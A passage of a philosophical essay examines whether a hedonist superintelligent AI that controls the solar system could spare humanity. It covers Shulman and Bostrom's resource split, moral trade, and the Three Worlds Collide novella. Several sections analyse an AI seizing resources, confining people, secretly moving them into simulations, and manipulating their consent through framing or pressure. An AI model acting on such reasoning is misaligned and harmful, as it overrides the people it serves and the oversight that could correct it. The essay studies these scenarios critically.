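Pearce suggests launching a utilitronium shockwave outwards from the edge of our civilisation. It would turn everything within reach into utilitronium, except for a negligible "island (or archipelago)" of minds like ours. He calls this compromise inelegant in theory but effective in practice.

The minds on Pearce's island would live on gradients of bliss, and even their worse moments could be better than our best. Pearce wants their bliss to vary because he thinks an intelligent mind has to respond differently to good and bad news, which a mind that always feels equally wonderful cannot do. The islanders could therefore look after the universe, which utilitronium could not do for itself. In the central case, though, a superintelligent AI could do that job.

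Pearce expects people who refuse to become utilitronium not to mind what happens to lifeless matter elsewhere. He thinks someone today would probably shrug if you asked whether an anonymous rock on the far side of the Moon could become utilitronium. Most people probably would, but they might feel differently about Saturn or all the stars, because people can care about the night sky without having any use for it.

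For people who put relieving suffering first, Pearce's island has an advantage over Bostrom's galaxy because nobody on it would suffer. Another participant in KatjaGrace's thread warned that some moral views can't coexist even in different galaxies. One civilisation might value noble struggle so highly that its members' suffering outweighed their enjoyment, and a negative utilitarian would object to that wherever it happened. But if people had to give up pain to stay on the island, they would lose some of the freedom the preserve was meant to protect.

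### Ninety-nine point nine nine per cent

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, put figures on a compromise of this kind. They use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, because they find "utility monster" pejorative. Hedonium would be a super-beneficiary, or an enormous number of them, if pleasure is all there is to well-being. They compare three policies:

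1. Humans get all the resources.
2. Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
3. Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

For a total utilitarian, giving humans 0.01 per cent of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human perspective it may also be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because even 0.01 per cent would make people far richer than today. That share of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 10,000 watts each, it would support about 4 × 10^18 people.

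Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to make such an arrangement last. A simple utilitarian would want to break it as soon as super-beneficiaries existed. Digital minds could also copy themselves so fast that an equal basic income for every mind would soon be too small to keep a human alive. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. They compare protecting humans to protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they ask whether it would be acceptable to design minds to consent, since many people would object to engineering children in that way.

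Simple hedonium would be easier to live alongside because it would not vote, claim an income or make copies of itself, and nobody would have to design it to consent to anything. The danger would come from the AI, which could decide at any time that humanity's share would be better as hedonium.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

The smallest part of the solar system that most people would accept as a preserve is probably Earth. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or one part in about two billion of the Sun's output. But it has about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the planets, a share several million times larger. How much hedonium the AI would give up by sparing Earth therefore depends on whether it would run out of energy or matter first.

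The table gives Earth's share of whatever limits the amount of hedonium. The last column shows the delay in converting the whole solar system that would lose as much pleasure as sparing Earth for the Sun's remaining five billion years.

| What the AI runs out of first | Earth's share | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1 part in 2.2 billion | 2 years |
| Matter from all the planets | 0.2% | 11 million years |
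| Matter from the four rocky planets | 50% | 2.5 billion years |

If the AI can use material from the giant planets, it would probably run out of sunlight before matter. The Sun could power 2 × 10^25 brain-equivalents. If the hardware for each weighed as much as a human brain, about 1.4 kilograms, the total would be only about 1 per cent of the planets' combined mass. The AI would then have plenty of matter without touching Earth, and would give up only the sunlight it left for Earth. But the same hardware would weigh more than twice as much as Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars combined. If the AI could use material only from those four planets, it would run out of matter first, and leaving Earth alone would halve the hedonium it could make.

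Sparing Earth would also take some extra engineering. Hedonium surrounding the Sun inside Earth's orbit would have to give off nearly all the energy it absorbed as heat. If the AI left a gap for Earth's sunlight but let this heat radiate equally in all directions, Earth would receive about twice as much energy as it does now, roughly what Venus gets. The AI would therefore have to direct the heat away from Earth.

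Häggström's objection still applies even when only the light is scarce. Earth receives one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which could power about 8.5 × 10^15 brain-equivalents, a million times the number of people alive today. If people died and hedonium used that sunlight instead, it would make up for everyone's lost years in about twenty minutes. A total hedonist who is certain of her theory and already in control should therefore not spare Earth just because it uses so little of the Sun's light.

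The two kinds of scarcity also affect how people should divide the solar system. Under Shulman and Bostrom's split, humanity's 0.01 per cent of the sunlight would be far more than Earth receives, but 0.01 per cent of the planets' mass is less than a twentieth of Earth's. If the AI divided each resource separately, it would have to take most of our planet apart. People would do better to give up some of their sunlight in return for keeping Earth whole, and an AI short of energy should agree to that.

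### Trade between moral views

Differences in people's moral views can also make trade possible, which Ord (2015) calls *moral trade* in a paper of the same name. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and Victoria cares about poverty but gives little. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and each thinks the world is better for the deal.

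He describes each option by how good it is on each of the two views. An option is *Pareto optimal* if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. But people won't freely agree to every Pareto optimal option, because each side compares it with the *default*, which is what happens if they don't trade. Shulman and Bostrom's three policies may all be Pareto optimal. But if humanity securely owned the solar system, people would lose up to a tenth of what they value by accepting the split, so a hedonist would have to offer them something in return. If a hedonist AI securely owned it, the AI would lose 0.01 per cent of what it values and get nothing in return.

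A deal is more likely when neither side knows who will end up in control. Suppose that without a deal, humanity gets everything with probability p and the AI gets everything otherwise. People who think the split is 90 per cent as good as having everything should prefer it to the gamble when p is below 90 per cent. The hedonist's chance of getting everything is 1 − p, so she should prefer the split when p is above 0.01 per cent. Both sides gain by agreeing when p is between those figures.

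In the central case the AI is already in control, so p is close to zero and humanity has nothing to offer. The AI might still spare Earth because it is unsure of its ethics, or because it had promised to and its makers built it to keep promises. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. If so, people would need to sign one before they lost their bargaining power.

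Forethought gives a version of Bostrom's preserve as an example of moral trade. In it, most people in a future society want an ordinary utopia, and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly the best future it could hope for, because the majority want a good home, perhaps close to where humanity began, while the utilitarians want as many galaxies as possible and do not care where they are. People who think humanity has final value could also accept the deal, since they want humanity to last but need not want it to fill more galaxies.

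A majority could still ruin the deal by voting to ban hedonium everywhere, even in distant galaxies they had no other use for. Forethought also worries that someone who doesn't care about suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless people who do care hand over their resources. Humans with a preserve of their own could use it to make dolorium. If they had only Earth's sunlight, they could cancel only about one part in two billion of the hedonium's value for someone who weighs pain and pleasure equally, but all of it for someone who thinks nothing outweighs torment. Shulman and Bostrom therefore recommend that any compromise limit the production of extreme misery, even if that leaves humans somewhat worse off. The limits would slightly reduce humanity's freedom, but few people want to make dolorium.

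### People who want the larger share

Some pluralists want more than a safe home. A commenter on *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* refused to hand over 99.9999 per cent of the universe, even if inhabited solar systems were spared, because they wanted much of that matter for art, culture and "diverse conscious beings". They didn't mind the hedonist converting a fair share, and would trade if doing so made their own part of the universe more blissful without much harm to their other goals.

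The table compares Shulman and Bostrom's three policies for the solar system from three points of view. They give the figures for the split in the top two rows. The bottom row assumes that the pluralist sees no value in hedonium and values a civilisation in proportion to its resources. For simplicity, the top row treats the pleasure in a human future as negligible.

| What someone wants | All to humanity | All to hedonium | 99.99% to hedonium |
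|---|---|---|---|
| As much pleasure as possible | About 0 | 100% | 99.99% |
| A rich and safe home for humanity | 100% | 0 | At least 90% |
| As much art and as many varied minds as possible | 100% | 0 | 0.01% |

If humanity would otherwise have had the whole solar system, the split loses 99.99 per cent of the future's value by this pluralist's standards. By Greaves's definition, that is an existential catastrophe at either threshold, even though everyone is alive and free. For someone who wants only a rich and safe home, the split is not a catastrophe at either threshold.

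Bargaining doesn't help this pluralist much. Suppose that without a deal she has a chance p of getting everything, and the hedonist gets everything otherwise. A split that gives her a share s is better for her than the gamble only if s is greater than p. The hedonist gets the rest, so the split is better for the hedonist only if s is less than p. No split is therefore better for both. If s equals p, each expects the same amount from the split as from the gamble, though they might still agree to a split to avoid a destructive fight.

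Forethought reaches the same conclusion about views on which value grows in proportion to resources. People who hold two such views can gain a lot from trade only if some *hybrid good* is nearly ideal on both, such as beings who are very blissful and very wise. Suppose a hedonist and a pluralist, who also values friendship and art, each control half of the Sun's output. They could pool it to make minds that get nine tenths as much pleasure from each joule as simple hedonium, and that have nine tenths as much of what the pluralist values as her ideal civilisation would. Each would then get 90 per cent of what they could get from the Sun's whole output, compared with 50 per cent if they used their halves separately. But if friendship and art took so much energy that these minds got only a hundredth as much pleasure from each joule as hedonium, the hedonist would refuse. Forethought thinks the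 best use of resources on each view is probably so specific that a hybrid would rarely be much good on both.

Views that seem close can be harder to reconcile than views that seem far apart. Forethought compares two people who worship different gods with a third who cares about the environment. The worshippers have more in common with each other, but either could make a better bargain with the environmentalist, since nobody can worship both gods. Similarly, a hedonist who wants ecstatic minds and one who wants more minds that are mildly contented would compete for the same energy, though either could easily make a deal with someone who only wanted to keep Earth.

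*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of trade between people who think a great future must stay recognisably human and people who want AI to become a radically different "worthy successor". The two groups could trade if those who want a human future would be content with one somewhere. If they think every star without human values is wasted, they are in the same position as the pluralist who wants most of the universe for art.

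Nobody knows how many people would be content with a small share once they could have a large one. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90 per cent assumes that most of what people want would take few resources by cosmic standards. Forethought points out that this need not be true even of selfish people. Someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or think that 2,000 blissful copies of himself are twice as good as 1,000. Once people have satisfied their modest wishes, they might spend any extra wealth on wishes that have no limit. They might accept a small preserve today and regret it when they are rich.

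An AI that is unsure of its ethics therefore has to consider what kind of pluralism might be true. In the earlier example, it gave hedonism a 20 per cent chance of being true and pluralism 80 per cent, and waiting had an expected value of 0.9. If pluralism requires only a rich and safe home for humanity, converting 99.99 per cent of the solar system now has an expected value of about 0.92, slightly better than waiting. If pluralism requires as much art and as many varied minds as possible, the expected value is about 0.2, the same as if the AI had spared nothing.

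## Humanity confined, or joining by choice

People with a share of their own decide what happens inside it. An AI could give them the same land, food and comfort but keep every important decision for itself. It might keep them on a reserve or in a simulation while it turned the rest of the solar system into hedonium. Alternatively, it could leave everyone free and convert only people who agreed. Nobody would die against their will in either case, so the objection to the reserve has to be about power, and the objection to conversion by agreement has to be about whether people really agreed and what would become of them and of humanity if they did.

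### Alive and powerless

Confinement leaves eight billion people alive and well, so it is not a catastrophe in the sense of extinction. It can still be one in the sense of losing humanity's potential, because people who are never allowed to leave the reserve or change its rules have lost most of what they could have become.

Whether they have lost it for good depends on the chance of release. Suppose a pluralist puts humanity's expected future at 0.2, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, and thinks hedonium and life on the reserve are worth almost nothing by comparison. If there is a chance r that the AI will eventually give the solar system back in time to restore those prospects, confinement has an expected value of 0.2r. By Greaves's definition, confinement is then an existential catastrophe if r is below 50 per cent when "a large fraction" means half, or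 below 10 per cent when it means 90 per cent.

Even someone who only wants humanity to have a rich and safe home has reason to doubt the reserve, because it is safe only while the AI wants it to be. Nobody living there could stop the AI if it changed its mind. If the chance of that were one in 1,000 each century, the reserve would last 100,000 years on average, a fifty-thousandth of the five billion years the Sun has left. For the reserve to have an even chance of lasting all five billion years, the risk would have to be about one in 72 million per century.

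Free people run risks too, and a careful AI might prevent wars and accidents that would kill them. Anyone who cares only about how long humanity lasts should therefore prefer confinement under a very reliable AI to freedom. But people on the reserve who notice a danger can't do something about it themselves, as free people could, and can only hope that the AI will.

A person on the reserve has lost her part in decisions that people used to make together, such as which laws to live under and whether to settle another planet. She might not feel that she had lost much, since hardly anyone today has a say in what happens to Saturn, and she could still choose whom to marry and what to study. But according to an old argument in political philosophy, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. By that standard everyone on the reserve is unfree,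 even if the AI grants every request. A hedonist will reply that happiness is what counts, and that a slave whose master never interferes is no less happy for being unfree.

The same argument casts doubt on the free share. Unless the AI has made a promise it cannot break, people on Earth govern themselves only because it lets them.

People who put relieving suffering first may prefer that humanity be confined to a reserve rather than given a share to use freely. On the reserve, the AI could prevent torture, untreated disease and factory farming, while free people might allow all of them. But if the AI itself began to cause suffering, nobody could stop it.

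### When people do not know

A simulation would take far less energy than a reserve. If the AI kept only people's brains alive and fed them a simulated world, eight billion brains at 20 watts each would use about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, not counting the energy needed to run the simulation. A hedonist AI therefore has a reason to prefer the simulation, and if people would resist moving into it, the AI also has a reason not to tell them about the move.

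A hedonist sees nothing wrong with a lie that nobody discovers, and she may think the truth would only make people miserable. For a pluralist who values knowledge and friendship, the harm depends on what the lie is about. If everyone shares one simulation, a woman who thinks her husband loves her can be right about that and wrong only about where they live. If the AI has simulated the husband too, and the simulation feels nothing, she is wrong about one of the most important things in her life. An astronomer would lose a great deal either way, since she would spend her career studying a sky the AI made up.

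Deception also takes away the little influence that confined people have. They could complain or ask for more room, and the AI might listen, but they have no reason to ask if they don't know they are on a reserve. If the AI lies because people would object to the truth, that is some evidence that they have a good objection.

In De Brigard's experiment, nearly half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay in the machine and forget they were in it. An AI could make everyone the same offer. Those who accepted would have agreed to be deceived, but their children would not have, so the AI would have to explain the situation to each child when they grew up.

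### The Superhappies' offer

Yudkowsky wrote about changing people for their own good in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella meant to illustrate points about metaethics and rational conduct. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their children, who are conscious and take days to die. The Superhappies have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble among themselves, and they feel other beings' suffering as their own.

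Humans horrify the Superhappies, much as the Babyeaters horrify humans. In *The Super Happy People*, the third part of the story, the ship's leader, Akon, protests that people have chosen to live with pain. The Superhappies' spokeswoman answers that this choice matters less to her species than to his, and that human children never made it, because a child in pain just wants the pain to stop.

She sets out her terms in *Three Worlds Decide*. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble. In exchange, the Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour, learn to make art that humans like, and come to want more complex pleasures, provided their total pleasure did not fall much. The Babyeaters would have to eat their children before the children became conscious. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would have extra infants and eat most of them before they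 became conscious.

Akon thinks this is a fair-minded offer, which the Superhappies would probably have made even if they had been weaker than humanity. Many readers prefer the ending in which humanity accepts it. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* suggests that this is because the Superhappies still have friends, make discoveries and build starships. People usually object to *wireheading*, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, because a wirehead would give these things up. The Superhappies' offer is therefore much easier to accept than an offer to become simple hedonium.

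Even so, Akon's acceptance is not valid consent. To give valid consent, a person has to understand what she is agreeing to, be able to refuse without being punished, and decide without being manipulated.

Akon does not understand what he is accepting, because the deal includes a gift that the software can translate only as "untranslatable 2", which the Superhappies believe will improve on human love. He also cannot safely refuse. When the ship's pilot says no, the crew's expert on alien minds points out that the Superhappies do not seem to be offering that option. They plan to change the Babyeaters by force, and they destroy the Babyeaters' ship after negotiations fail.

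Manipulation is harder to judge, because the Superhappies never say anything they do not believe. But they first appear on screen as a man so handsome that a crew member has to warn Akon not to be dazzled. Later their software makes the spokeswoman look more sympathetic, and Akon finds her much easier to deal with. She also asks him to decide quickly because Babyeater children are dying while he thinks, which is true but still puts pressure on him.

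In the other ending, the crew can put the rest of humanity out of the Superhappies' reach only by blowing up an inhabited star system, which kills the crew and fifteen billion other people. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a discussion of the ending in which humanity accepts, called it a novice mistake for a utilitarian to leave people without an acceptable choice, because this drives them to desperate acts such as suicide. If the commenter is right, even Superhappies who cared only about happiness had a reason to offer humanity an acceptable alternative.

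### An AI that can talk anyone round

An AI that wanted valid consent could do better than the Superhappies by telling people everything it knew, setting no deadline and promising a good life to anyone who refused. But if the AI were far more persuasive than any human, there would still be reason to doubt whether people had understood the choice, been able to refuse and made up their own minds.

People agree to operations they have never had, but they can talk to former patients first. Nobody could talk to someone who had become simple hedonium, so the only source of information about what it is like would be the AI making the offer.

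The AI would also control how attractive it was to refuse. It could pressure people to join without threatening them, by letting life on Earth become slightly dull or by developing new medicines slowly. Life for those who refused might get worse even if the AI did nothing. If 999 people in every 1,000 joined, eight million would remain, enough for a small country, but a town of 20,000 would have 20 left. Many of those 20 might then join because everyone they knew had gone. To keep refusal a real option, the AI would have to help those who stayed find one another and live together.

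An AI could manipulate people without saying anything false. Suppose it can predict that a woman will agree to join if it describes the bliss before the loss of her memories, and refuse if the order is reversed. Both descriptions are accurate, and the AI has to use one of them, so it chooses her answer by choosing the order. If it could have got her to refuse just as easily, her agreement is strong evidence of what the AI wants but very weak evidence of what is good for her.

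An AI could persuade people without manipulating them. If hedonism is true and the AI can explain why, perhaps everyone who understands the explanation will agree. But we would also expect everyone to agree if the AI could persuade anyone of anything.

People could reduce the AI's influence by writing the explanation themselves and giving everyone the same text, with the points in a randomly chosen order. They could then spend years discussing it without the AI. A second AI could argue for refusing, but if one AI was much more persuasive, that difference would mainly determine the result.

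It would also help if the AI promised to leave Earth alone permanently, even if everyone chose to join, because this would remove its motive to pressure people. All the human bodies on Earth make up about one part in 5 × 10^15 of the mass of the planets, so converting them would produce hardly any extra hedonium. A hedonist AI would want the sunlight and land it had set aside for people who refuse. If it had promised to spare Earth only as long as anyone there refused, it would gain almost nothing until the last person agreed. The last few people would then be under the greatest pressure, because their agreement would give the AI an entire planet's energy.

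### Children, holdouts and majorities

Akon tells the Superhappies that he cannot speak for all of humanity. Their spokeswoman asks whether he is an unusual decision-maker. When he says he is not, she concludes that other people would probably decide as he does. She may be right, but predicting that people would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. A surgeon who knows that 90 per cent of patients accept an operation still has to ask the next one. A reader of *The Super Happy People* compared asking Akon to speak for humanity to asking Columbus to speak for all of Eurasia.

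A vote would be fairer than one man's decision, but it would not make forced conversion acceptable. A majority can reasonably choose the route of a new road because everyone has to use the same one, whereas each person can decide separately whether to become hedonium. If 60 per cent voted to convert everyone, 3.2 billion people would lose their lives or their minds because others had outvoted them. A majority has a better claim to decide matters that people share, such as how much of Jupiter to let the AI use.

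The Superhappies' strongest argument is about children. A baby with an ear infection does not think, as an adult may, that pain makes life deeper. One reader of the story suggested that the Superhappies invite human infants to leave their parents, and predicted that all the infants would go. Another replied that children need years to develop minds capable of consenting to such an offer.

Parents already consent on behalf of their children, for example to an anaesthetic before a doctor sets a broken arm, because the child needs it now and will probably be glad of it later. A child has no such immediate need for conversion, which could wait until adulthood. The child's being glad of it later wouldn't justify it either, because hedonium that could have an opinion would be pleased with whatever the AI had done.

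A reader of *Three Worlds Decide* proposed a compromise in which people would be born with pain switched off but could choose to switch it on. This would spare children pain without deciding what they should become. But pain warns people that they are injuring themselves, so the AI would have to protect children in some other way.

Even if every adult who joined gave valid consent, humanity might slowly disappear without anyone deciding that it should. If 10 per cent of each generation joined before having children and everyone else had two children per couple, each generation would be a tenth smaller than the last. Eight billion people would dwindle to nobody in about 217 generations, or roughly 6,000 years. An average of 2.25 children per couple among those who stay would be enough to prevent this. The share who join might also fall, since parents who refused might pass on their reluctance.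 Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters in itself can hope for either outcome, but if people are free to join, she can't insist that anyone stay.

### Whether anyone who joins survives

A person who agrees to conversion because she wants to be happy gets what she wants only if she still exists afterwards. Pearce compares conversion with a large increase in someone's *hedonic set-point*, the level of happiness she tends to return to after good or bad news. A person with a higher set-point would seem to keep most of her values, memories and preferences, so people find it easier to believe that she would still be herself than after conversion. Pearce leaves open whether this continuity matters morally and whether the idea of a lasting self makes sense.

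What happens to a woman who agrees to join depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On a *psychological* view, a future person is you if an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects you to them. On a *biological* view, you are a living animal and you last as long as that animal does. The table shows how the two views apply to things an AI might do to her.

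| What the AI does | Psychological view | Biological view |
|---|---|---|
| Takes her body apart and uses the material to make blissful minds | She dies | She dies |
| Raises the set-point in her living brain | She survives | She survives |
| Copies her mind into hardware and destroys her body | She survives | She dies |
| Gradually removes everything except bliss from her living brain | She survives for a time | She survives |

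If the AI uses her only as raw material, she dies on both views, even if she agreed. The AI would mislead her if it told her she would be happy, the same mistake six-year-old Emma made. She could still agree for the sake of the new minds, as someone might give up her life for a cause, but she would need to know that none of the pleasure would be hers. A hedonist who thinks there is no deeper self will say it makes no difference whose pleasure it is.

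The last row is harder to judge. Suppose the AI removes 1 per cent of a woman's remaining memories, desires and character traits each year. Half of them are left after 69 years, and less than 1 per cent after 500. Her mind changes little from one year to the next, so on the psychological view her continuity is unbroken and she is still there. But someone who cares about direct connections between the first mind and the last will think almost nothing of her is left.

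If the process ends in simple hedonium, even the chain breaks. Pearce notes that orgasmic bliss has no "intentional object", meaning it is not about anything. A mind that contains nothing else has no memories or plans to connect it to the woman it came from. On the biological view she would still be alive, as a patient with very severe dementia is, but this is probably not what she hoped for when she agreed. Hedonium that remembers and reflects would be better for her, though it would probably use more energy.

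One advantage of gradual change is that a person can withdraw consent at any point. But each step makes her happier and removes some of what might have led her to stop. A mother could protect herself by telling the AI at the start not to continue once she no longer recognised her daughter. A century later, blissful and unable to recognise her daughter, she might beg it to go on, and the AI would have to decide whether to follow her original instruction or her new one.

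The Superhappies' bargain is much less drastic. Akon expects that people will still have art, stories and love, and they would presumably keep their memories and bodies, so each person would survive on both views. When the pilot protests that the aliens want to make people inhuman, he is worried about what humanity would become. Someone who shares his loyalty to humanity as it is can object to a change even if it kills nobody.

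### Four outcomes compared

The last table compares each outcome with the future humanity could otherwise expect, assuming that the hedonium feels only pleasure. In every row, the AI converts all the matter it does not leave to people. In the last row, it turns people into simple hedonium only if they give valid consent, and it leaves everyone else a secure home. The judgments in the rights column are about what the AI does, and those in the other columns are about how things turn out.

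| Outcome | Hedonist | Pluralist | Rights | Human survival | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All killed | Best: all the energy makes pleasure | Catastrophe, unless pleasure counts for a great deal | Gravely wrong: nobody agreed to die | Catastrophe: humanity is gone | Good if painless: suffering ends |
| A free share | Nearly the best: a little energy wasted | Good if a modest home is enough, catastrophe if not | Acceptable: people govern themselves | Good: humanity continues | Mixed: free people may still cause suffering |
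| Confined | Nearly the best: people use little energy | Great loss: little freedom, and little knowledge if deceived | Wrong: the AI rules people without their consent | Insecure: survival depends on the AI | Good if the AI prevents suffering |
| Joined by choice | Very good, and better if everyone joins | Loss: those who join keep only pleasure | Acceptable, but valid consent is hard to secure | Uncertain: enough people must refuse | Good: those who join stop suffering |
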